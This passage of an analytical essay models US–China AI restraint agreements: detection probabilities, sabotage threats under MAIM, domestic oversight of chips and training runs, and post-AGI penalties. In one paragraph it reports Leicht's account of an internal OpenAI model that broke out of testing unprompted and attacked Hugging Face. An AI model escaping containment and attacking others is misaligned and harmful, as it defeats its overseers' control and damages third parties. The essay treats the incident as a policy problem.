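Punishing a cheat by returning to the race takes away the benefits of the agreement but leaves the cheat no worse off than if there had never been one, and perhaps with a head start. If sanctions also reduce the cheat's payoff by 1.3 in the pause game, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 32 to 20 per cent.

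A state also gains less from cheating if its rival can quickly return to the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that states could enforce through features built into AI chips with agreements that only verify compliance. Either side could suddenly abandon an agreement of the second kind. That makes it look fragile, but it also means a cheater would struggle to build a large lead, because its rival could leave on detecting a breach. If verification worked almost in real time, the cheater would have to turn its advantage into something decisive very fast, perhaps within hours.

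For monitoring to deter a country from cheating, the country must also believe that its rival would respond by racing. In the pause game, a country that detects cheating gets 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it races. But if the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above about 53 per cent instead of 40, the game would become Chicken, and the country would do better to keep waiting. The cheat would then get 3.2 whether or not its rival found out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

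The same problem appears when *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the risks from its own simulated scenario instead of the illustrative ones. In that scenario, a race from the start has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a leading country would rather stay paused than respond to a rival's secret advance. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race easier to survive. Fear of catastrophe thus supports restraint if the danger comes mostly from the cheat's own programme, but weakens it if the danger comes mostly from the response.

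Sanctions raise a similar doubt, since they usually hurt the country that imposes them as well. States can reduce the doubt by settling the response beforehand. *Proving the Negative*, an article on the defence and foreign policy website War on the Rocks, outlines a deal in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size, and would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. This makes it more awkward for a government to ignore a breach, though retaliating would hurt it just as much.

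### Sabotage and its critics

Sabotage seems to give the victim of cheating an alternative to joining a dangerous race or doing nothing, because it slows the cheat down instead of speeding up the victim. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage methods ranging from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

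In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a believable threat of attack would deter a state. A state that halts its AI programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would have lost in the attack. In the compliance condition, sabotage that only cancels the cheat's gain makes L equal to G. With G = 3, H = 0 and L = 3, the detection probability has to be 100 per cent, so any chance of escaping notice makes cheating worthwhile.

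This objection is strongest when the alternative to racing is giving up AI altogether. Under mutual restraint, a complying state can keep using and selling its legal programme. If sabotage also destroyed that programme, and the programme was worth 6, L would be 9 and a detection probability of 33 per cent would be enough to deter cheating.

The critics also doubt that states would or could carry out the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets in its rival's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state could also prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence first. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

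Others compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that the victim would very probably be able to retaliate. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, concludes in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal in its current form doesn't meet established conditions for successful deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond.

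Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several of these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also consider the comparison with nuclear retaliation misleading, because MAIM is a threat to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds and can therefore work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage.

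Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. One critic objected that this stage might last only days or weeks, but they reply that most projections put it at months to years before superintelligence, long enough to intervene. They add that deterrence can work even if the red line is somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

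They reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a more modest claim than the word "deterrence" suggests, because a rival that races more slowly and carefully has still broken an agreement to hold back.

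The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. RAND's researchers are considering an attack that stops a superpower's AI effort. Punishing a breach of an agreed limit might take much less, since the victim only needs to cancel the cheater's head start. A cyberattack or an interruption in chip supplies might be enough. But the victim would first have to find the secret project, and saboteurs may not be able to find one that was hidden well enough to escape inspectors.

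As an alternative, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make such attacks less tempting by hiding, dispersing and strengthening their facilities. But hidden and dispersed facilities are also harder to count, so a state that follows this advice may find it harder to show that it is complying with a limit, unless it gives inspectors information it keeps from everyone else.

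### When a state is not a single actor

The compliance condition treats each state as a single decision-maker and includes no other actors. The game in *Agreements Have a Clock* does the same, and assumes each government has already coordinated its own laboratories.

Other countries matter partly because a party to a deal could cheat there. *Proving the Negative* treats its two-country deal as a simplification, since a real one would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity. If a third country with its own programme seems likely to build AGI soon whatever the first two do, they have less future cooperation to lose, so L falls. A country with no strong programme could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best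 models.

Openly released models spread AI beyond any group of governments, because anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, noting that AI is developed in commercial clouds and that a single copy of a model's weights is easy to compress and smuggle out, which makes both monitoring and response very difficult.

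Open release has mixed effects on the compliance condition. A state that publishes its best model gives away much of its lead, so G is smaller for a state that expects its advances to become public. But H, the extra danger that a cheat adds, may shrink too. If terrorists or careless developers can cause a catastrophe with a downloaded model, a state may think its own restraint makes little difference. The rivals may also disagree about whether an agreement should cover open models. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials as toying with restrictions on open models, while Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see the models as a long-term source of influence.

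Governments are divided internally as well. In an October 2026 interview, Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, dismissed a US–Chinese treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to deal with each other directly after a deadly AI accident. A deal between presidents would be quicker to make, but a later president could drop it more easily. A rival that expected this would have less reason to comply, because it would have less future cooperation to lose.

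Companies are the hardest case, because they build the systems that an agreement would limit. A firm that secretly exceeded the limit would keep much of the profit but suffer only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. If a foreign government responded by restarting its own programme, that would harm the firm's country far more than the firm. The firm would be in a position like the last case in the table, where no level of detection is enough to deter cheating. Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, found a similar gap between what companies want collectively and what each has reason to do. The heads of rival companies were calling for restraint, but their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

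Some dangerous events may happen without anyone deciding to cause them. Leicht describes how an internal OpenAI model, without being told to, broke out of testing and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack breached no international limit, but a similar accident under an agreement could look like a breach. Punishing the country where it happened would be a false alarm in the sense used above, and would weaken the reward for complying.

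The single-actor assumption can still be useful, because governments can gain control over companies. Leicht expects the American state to do so as AI becomes a matter of national security, and points to limits on access to frontier models and the growing role of intelligence agencies in AI policy. A government can also make foreign punishment matter to a firm by adding penalties of its own, such as fines or the loss of a licence, but only if it knows what the firm is doing.

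## Why restraint needs oversight at home

A government that doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing can't hold them to a limit or show a rival that they are keeping to one. In the first stage of RAND's October 2026 model, oversight counts as a burden of restraint only where it goes beyond a state's domestic needs. A state that would license large training runs anyway, because it fears accidents or terrorism, therefore gets part of the evidence that its companies are complying without any added burden.

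### What a state has to know about itself

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state must show that its declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules. It must also show that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for everything its known data centres do and ruling out hidden ones.

Suppose a country contains a million AI chips and its government knows where 99 per cent of them are. It could open all of those to inspectors and still have 10,000 chips unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues treat the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale, so the missing chips would be enough for a serious secret project. Even an honest government couldn't tell its rival what those chips were doing, because it wouldn't know.

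RAND recommends several forms of oversight, which would serve different purposes. A register of computing power would give inspectors a total to check against. Licences would tie large training runs to a known developer, and audits would show whether the paperwork matches what is on site. Incident reports would help a rival tell an accident from a breach.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how a government could build such a system gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, the largest yet attempted, and might later need approval for them. Data centres would report how they use their chips. An auditor could check the reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether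 the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

At first this system would only assure a government that no company was secretly conducting a frontier training run on its territory. In Belfield's plan, an international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Foreign inspectors would check existing records, which is much easier than surveying another country's industry from scratch.

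Good records also protect a state that complies, because they make false accusations rarer. Suppose oversight raises the chance of catching a cheat from 10 to 40 per cent and lowers the chance of accusing an innocent state from 10 to 5 per cent. The gap between these chances grows from zero to 35 percentage points, well above the 22 needed in the earlier example with a shared danger.

### Why the costlier side decides

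A state that invests in oversight at home makes its own cheating easier to detect. This is an odd thing to invest in, but the state benefits because its rival can then hold back more safely.

A state's investment in domestic oversight leads to restraint only if its rival invests too. Suppose, for illustration, that a state that cheats has a 10 per cent chance of being caught by its rival if it has no domestic oversight and a 40 per cent chance if it does, and that deterrence requires a 22 per cent chance. If only state A builds oversight, state B can be fairly confident that A is complying, but A has little chance of catching B. B therefore has reason to cheat. A expects this and won't hold back, even though it has built oversight.

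In RAND's model, whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that would lose more from transparency. If each state would gain 4 from restraint but B would lose 5 from oversight, B won't build that oversight whatever A does. This is true even if A would lose nothing from oversight.

Similarly, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The country with less to gain sets the limit in that game, whereas in RAND's model it is the country with higher costs. The two results are compatible if the obstacle is the state whose costs are highest relative to its gains. For example, a state will refuse an agreement that costs it 2 and is worth 1.5 to it, even if its rival would accept a cost of 3 for an agreement worth 4.

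The cost of monitoring can greatly affect how long a pause is sustainable. In the paper's worked example, a pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The paper counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out the security a state may lose by becoming transparent, which could be the larger part.

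Belfield expects compliance with rules for the largest training runs to cost a small fraction of what developers spend, because the rules would affect only a few companies, each once or twice a year. That estimate depends on progress continuing to come from ever larger concentrations of chips. If better algorithms allowed smaller projects to reach the frontier, or if developers could spread training over many sites, oversight would have to cover far more of the industry.

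It is also hard to tell which of the two leading rivals would find oversight more burdensome. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises a plan for a US–Chinese agreement because it assumes each country has the strengths of both. China can direct firms and mobilise industry, but its political system is poorly suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of work linked to the military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but less power to direct companies quickly.

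If Friedman is right, Beijing might find it easy to set up a register but hard to produce a believable audit, while Washington might have more trouble making its companies take part. An agreement requiring identical institutions in both countries would then be harder to carry out than one that let each side produce equivalent evidence in its own way.

### The trap of mutual doubt

Two states may not build oversight even when each would gain more from restraint than it would lose by building. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from RAND. Restraint is worth V = 4 to each state, but only if both build oversight. Building it lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 3. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

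| | B builds oversight | B stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds oversight** | 3, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **A stays opaque** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Both states do better if both build than if neither does. But a state that builds alone loses what it spent, so this is a coordination game, and staying opaque is an equilibrium too. Building pays only if

believed chance that the rival also builds > cost/V.

A must therefore put the chance above 25 per cent, and B must put it above 75 per cent.

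Suppose B is only 60 per cent sure that A will build. That isn't enough for B, so it stays opaque. A needs much less reassurance, but if it understands B's position, it expects B to stay opaque and does the same. B's doubt has caused the outcome B was worried about, even though both governments wanted restraint.

RAND warns that in an "opaque world", mutual doubt can trap rivals. Even if an alarming accident later persuaded both governments to stop, they would still need registers, auditors and reliable records before either could verify that the other had stopped.

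One way out is for A to build oversight first. Once B can see that A has done so, B gets a payoff of 1 if it builds too and 0 if it doesn't, so it builds. A can foresee this, so it has good reason to start. But B has to see working oversight, not just a new law. A rival may need years to learn whether a newly announced register is complete, and a new administration could abolish it in the meantime.

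Building in stages reduces the risk. If B divides its investment into four equal parts and continues only while A keeps pace, it risks 0.75 at a time instead of 3. Friedman favours this kind of gradual approach, starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

Rivalry already seems to discourage oversight. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China appeared to be retreating from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI, as each government tried not to fall behind the other. This differs slightly from the trap in the table, because the lawmakers worried about losing speed rather than about paying for oversight that a rival wouldn't match. But the retreat still leaves both countries with less of the evidence that an agreement would need.

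### Helping a rival to become transparent

RAND recommends that states consider lowering a rival's costs through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. In the example, help that cuts B's cost from 3 to 1.5 lowers the confidence it needs in A from 75 to 37.5 per cent, so B now builds if it is 60 per cent sure of A.

The help also makes A more confident. Suppose A thinks B's trust in it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Without help, B's trust must exceed 75 per cent. A sees a 25 per cent chance of that, which leaves it indifferent between building and staying opaque. With help, the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent, so the chance rises to 62.5 per cent, far more than A needs.

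Whether A should pay for this depends partly on when it pays. If the help costs A the full 1.5 that it saves B, and A pays in advance, A's expected payoff is 0.625 × 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 0, no better than doing nothing. If A pays only when B builds, the expected payoff rises to 0.625 × (4 − 1.5) − 1, or about 0.56. A shared platform that is useful only to a participating state may therefore be a better form of help than a grant.

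Help can make possible an agreement that one side would otherwise refuse. Suppose each side would get a benefit of 4, and oversight would cost A 1 and B 5. The total benefit of 8 exceeds the total cost of 6, but B won't build oversight because its own cost exceeds its benefit. If A covers 1.5 of B's cost, A still gains 1.5 and B gains 0.5. However, B knows its own costs better than A does, and has a reason to exaggerate them.

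A more serious objection is that the help could make the rival's AI better. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples of safety methods with other uses. A test of whether a model can assist a cyberattack could also help developers train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Safer systems might also encourage China to use AI in more dangerous military roles.

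The commentary describes how American officials faced the same question with permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Earlier contact between experts had made this cooperation easier. The United States was less willing to help Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

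According to RAND's commentary, a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, although Chinese researchers might discover most of the same technical methods anyway. In RAND's view, cooperating on risk management and incident reporting is safer than sharing technical methods. Each side could also help the other, since China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting when the commentary appeared.

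This objection applies more to some kinds of help than others. A rival would learn little about building stronger models from advice on keeping a chip register or investigating accidents. Jointly designed monitoring hardware is riskier. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such work could require detailed knowledge of existing chips, and that a partner might secretly insert a backdoor that let it fake compliance. The low-cost shared platform would then protect only one side.

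### Secrets, power and speed

Transparency can be dangerous even if nobody tampers with the equipment. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also learn about its security systems and hardware weaknesses. Friedman notes that each side must trust the other not to use inspections for spying. A full register could also help an attacker choose targets, although the largest data centres are hard to hide anyway.

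Tools that check compliance without revealing models, data or code could reduce this risk. States can also limit what they expose by separating what they collect from what they share. Suppose B's loss of 3 consists of 1 from collecting the information and 2 from letting A check it. If B reveals nothing until A has built its own oversight, B risks losing only 1. Building is then worthwhile for B when the chance that A also builds, multiplied by 4 − 2, exceeds 1. B therefore needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that A will build, instead of more than 75 per cent. B would still have to guard its records, because foreign spies would want a central file on the whole industry.

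Oversight can also do harm at home. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could hinder innovation and centralise information and power. They suggest confining verification to large-scale computing, which would spare most researchers and small firms. They also urge caution with monitoring devices that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

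Participants in the policy games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* repeatedly worried that a few companies with transformative AI could resist oversight and capture political processes. The report recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier systems independently instead of relying on what laboratories tell them. A state that depends on self-reporting has little proof to offer a rival that its companies are observing a limit, because a company that exceeds the limit can leave that out of its reports.

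Closer control might also speed up the race. A government that knows where all the chips are, and can decide who uses them, can more easily gather them for a national project. Besides domestic regulation and an international agency, Belfield proposes a public–private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Belfield argues that this could be less adversarial than projects run by big technology companies or single states, but a government left outside might see it as an attempt to win the race.

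If oversight helps a state to race, a rival can't take it as a sign that the state means to hold back. Audits and incident reports raise this problem less than powers to allocate chips do, because they produce evidence without giving the government more computing power. But a government also needs some power over companies to stop them from breaking an agreement, so it can't avoid the problem entirely just by collecting information.

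### When the government itself cheats

Oversight at home is much better at exposing a disobedient company than a dishonest government. A state could inspect its firms thoroughly while leaving its own secret project off the register. Suppose oversight raises the chance of detecting a company's breach from 10 to 80 per cent, but the chance of detecting a government project only from 10 to 15 per cent. If deterrence requires a 22 per cent chance of detection, the state can now control its companies, but its rival still can't rely on the state itself to hold back.

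The register makes a secret project harder to run, because the government must explain where the missing chips went and keep its false records consistent. A rival also needs evidence outside the government's control. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as largely separate checks. How well these would work is uncertain, and depends partly on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

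States could also penalise a government that refuses outside checks. Belfield proposes that only countries with internationally certified oversight should be able to import the most advanced chips. This would put pressure on a country that depends on imports, but much less on one that can make its own chips or controls the supply.

Friedman argues that verification can't produce a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing, while one that let China catch up might be unacceptable to Washington. In the example, V may therefore be far below 4, or even negative, for one of the rivals, and then even free oversight wouldn't help. Friedman still considers stronger domestic regulatory capacity a sensible investment.

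Affordable monitoring and a worthwhile agreement also don't guarantee that the rivals will hold back. Two governments with complete and honest registers could still race openly if each expected the other to race.

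## Why verification weakens as AGI nears

RAND finds that verification weakens as rivals come to believe AGI is near, because less time remains to punish cheating. Near the end of the race, only post-AGI instruments may still deter it.

### Running out of rounds

The compliance condition shows how quickly this can happen. Cheating doesn't pay if the detection probability is at least (G − H)/L, the net gain from cheating divided by what the cheat loses if its rival finds out. Keep G = 3 and H = 1, and suppose that a detected cheat loses 1 in each later round. The game lasts (1 − h)/h rounds beyond the present one on average, so

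L = (1 − h)/h.

A penalty P that takes effect after AGI arrives adds to what a detected cheat loses, so the minimum detection probability becomes (G − H)/(L + P). In the last column of the table, P = 4.

| Arrival chance per round (h) | L | Detection needed | Detection needed with a post-AGI penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22% | 15% |
| 25% | 3 | 67% | 29% |
| 33.3% | 2 | 100% | 33% |
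| 50% | 1 | impossible | 40% |
| 90% | 0.1 | impossible | 49% |

Without the penalty, deterrence fails once the chance of AGI arriving passes one-third, because a rival would do better by cheating even if it were certain to be caught. With the penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating never exceeds 50 per cent, however near AGI is.

A round in this example is the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes a year, the agreement breaks down when the rivals expect AGI in less than about three years. If it takes three months, and the gains and losses per round shrink in proportion, the agreement can last until they expect AGI in about nine months. Faster inspection therefore lets the agreement last longer, as well as raising the chance of detection.

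The table holds the gain from cheating fixed, but that gain may grow as AGI gets nearer. It does so if a one-round head start affects who wins only when AGI arrives during that round. Unless the shared danger grows as fast, the detection requirement then rises more steeply than the table shows.

The result depends on how near the states believe AGI to be, and they may be wrong. Suppose inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a cheat, which is enough to deter a government that puts the chance of AGI arriving at 15 per cent. If a laboratory's announcement then persuades the government that the chance is 25 per cent, the same inspectors no longer deter it, even if the announcement was false. Conversely, two governments that wrongly think AGI is remote could keep to an agreement until it arrives.

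A government also has to guess what its rival believes. It may think AGI is decades away, but if it believes its rival thinks AGI is near, it will expect the rival to cheat and see little point in complying.

Cooperation could break down long before AGI seems close. If both states know that the chance of AGI arriving will pass one-third in round six, they expect no cooperation from then on, and cooperation unravels in the earlier rounds too, as Becker and Cudd observed. A large enough post-AGI penalty prevents this by deterring cheating even in the last round, which is one reason to develop such penalties early. RAND's own reason for starting early is that punishment backed by detection can still reinforce the penalties then.

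### A clock that runs during a pause

Verification can weaken even if both countries have stopped advancing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models a pause that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. One country, the follower, is six months behind the other.

If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, 81 per cent of its progress would come from diffusion, meaning methods that spread from the leader. Diffusion would fade as the gap closed, and the follower would then rely on its own slower research.

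During the pause the gap stays the same, but chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. A secret project launched two years into the pause would have 16 times as much computing power as one launched at the start, and would do research four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The leader's response window also shrinks, because the leader has to restart before the follower overtakes it.

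Monitoring in this model produces findings at random, at a rate that depends on how much the countries spend. As in the pause game described earlier, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the response window is enough to deter the follower. A secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, but on average the follower would gain nothing by trying one.

At the start of the pause, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a secret project has a 32 per cent chance of finding it within 12 months. After two years, the average detection time has to fall to 15 months. The table shows how the chance of timely detection would fall if the countries never improved their monitoring, and what the pause is worth to each country if they pay for enough monitoring.

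| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Chance of timely detection with the original monitoring | Value of pausing with enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 28% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 20% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 17% | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so after two years both would rather race than pause with adequate monitoring. Before monitoring costs, the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. Spending all 1.5 on monitoring would buy one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months, the critical window, to reach a 32 per cent chance of detection. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window after 18.9 months, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than the pause gains over a race.

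Gan and RAND have found different problems, and real rivals could face both at once. In RAND's illustration, deterrence requires a higher probability of detection as AGI nears. In Gan's game, the required probability stays at 32 per cent but becomes more expensive to achieve. Gan examines one review date at a time and leaves out future renewals of the agreement, so the calculation doesn't include the loss of future punishment.

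### Slowing the clock

If monitoring costs half as much, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that, a 36-month pause has less time left than a cheating follower would need to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. At the original monitoring cost, committing the follower to do as much safety research as the leader extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

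Slow reactions shorten cooperation. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. The same happens if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. In Gan's equations, the countdown to the end of cooperation would stop if computing power stopped growing, which suggests that a pause should limit the stock of chips as well as their use.

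A fixed inspection standard can also become outdated. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project will catch it in time if it started with the pause, but too late if it started a year later. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

Similar rivals have the least time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. That rules out an agreement at the original monitoring cost, though not at half of it. If the rivals are level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but never begins if six months is enough.

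In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race, 27 per cent after a one-year mutual pause and 7 per cent after a two-year one. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the chance after a two-year pause is 79 per cent, mainly because the follower does less safety research.

The dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the model's values for survival and control, and the monitoring costs are also illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from another group's judgements, and the share of progress due to diffusion is an output of the model, not a measurement. The game also assumes that findings are always true. When the simulation's own risks replace the milder illustrative ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

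More fundamentally, cheating may not help the follower reach AGI first. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause but still loses the race, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. The leader reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's secret advance therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

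Gan presents the model as a test for longer pauses, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A*, in which the United States and China stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. *Plan A* also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. These measures would make secret leads less valuable, but by Gan's reasoning they would also shorten the response window, since more rivals would be nearly level.

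### The final sprint

An agreement that survives these pressures may still fail at the last step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models the point at which either of two states could deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and its value V goes mostly to the first state, while the other gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same damage D. The expected payoffs are

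- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state prefers to go first once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however bad the catastrophe.

Suppose π = 0.8, D = 20 and I = 1, and the winner takes everything (S = 0). A state would rather deploy than come second once V passes 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 3, deploying first is worth −2.6 and coming second is worth −4. Raising D to 100 leaves the lower limit at 1.25 but raises the upper limit to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

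This depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −2.6, so a state that trusted its rival to wait should wait too. Tan makes the assumption deliberately. Abraham and colleagues modelled the choice between racing and holding back, while Tan's paper concerns a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

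A state has even more reason not to wait if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, then with D = 20 it gains an extra 2 by going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy than come second even if AGI had no economic value.

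According to Tan, verification slows the race during development but destabilizes the endgame, when one side may break out. A plausible explanation is that a well-verified agreement keeps the rivals close together, so either could win with a short sprint. Gan's results for similar rivals suggest the same.

Tan also expects that accidents short of an existential disaster won't stop the race, because the winner would still take all. This conflicts with Jeremie Harris's prediction that a deadly AI accident would push the American and Chinese presidents into a pause. The model supports Tan only if each side still expects the other to deploy. An accident that visibly frightened both governments could change that expectation.

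### Rewards and penalties after AGI

Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the example with D = 20, the suicide region disappears if the state that comes second gets at least 44 per cent of AGI's value. At the higher stakes of D = 100, that share rises to about 49 per cent, which is nearly an equal split.

Giving the loser a share of the prize regardless of its conduct lowers G, because coming first is worth less. If a rival caught cheating forfeits the share, it also acts as the penalty P. Suppose the arrival chance is 50 per cent, so L = 1. An unconditional share that cuts G from 3 to 2 makes deterrence possible only if detection is certain. If a rival caught cheating also forfeits a share worth 1, the required chance of detection falls to 50 per cent. The instruments RAND recommends are conditional in this way.

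Unlike a return to racing, a post-AGI penalty can punish cheating that is discovered late. Suppose L = 1 and P = 4, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time and a 45 per cent chance of detecting it eventually. A state that cheats would then lose 0.2 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2 on average, which cancels its net gain from cheating. Tamper-proof records could therefore deter a state from cheating even if nobody could examine them fully until the race was over.

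States could also use escrow, with each placing something valuable with a third party that would return it only if the state had complied. The deposit would be made before AGI, so nobody would have to rely on a later promise to pay. But money that is valuable now might mean little to a state whose economy AGI had transformed. A stake in the rival's AI industry would keep its value better, as long as the rival continued to honour it.

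A leader could also offer technology in return for restraint. If it released useful systems in stages, the follower would have something to lose at each stage and less reason to build the same systems secretly. But the technology might also help the follower catch up. In Gan's model, catching up shortens the leader's response window and makes the next stage of the agreement harder to police.

Tan also suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Tan concedes that no one could enforce this after an existential catastrophe, but argues that it would still discourage unsafe deployment, because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. Liability would be less of a deterrent to a state that expects to win the race and then control the courts.

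### Punishing a winner

The same problem affects every instrument that relies on the winner's cooperation. If the cheater loses the race, a compliant winner can easily punish it by refusing to share. But if the cheater wins, it would have to punish itself or compensate a rival that might no longer be able to make demands.

Suppose cheating gives a state a 70 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and the penalty of 4 applies only if it loses. The expected penalty for detected cheating is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. At an arrival chance of 50 per cent, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 40 to 91 per cent. Post-AGI penalties of this kind therefore deter a state less the more it expects to win by cheating.

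Outside enforcement would be possible if AGI didn't make its owner invincible. A loser with nuclear weapons, or a group of other states, could still punish the winner. The prize for coming first would also be smaller, as would the need for post-AGI penalties. *Plan A* tries to preserve this leverage through what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a term that implies each side could wreck the other's computing power. That would let a wronged state punish its rival without the rival's consent, but it would require both sides to keep their data centres vulnerable.

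*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise. It considers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". "Restraint" here means limits on how a country uses its power after it has built advanced AI, not limits on building it. The main aim is to prevent a frightened rival from starting a war before the United States gains that advantage. Such assurances could also make coming second less frightening, and so reduce a rival's reason to cheat.

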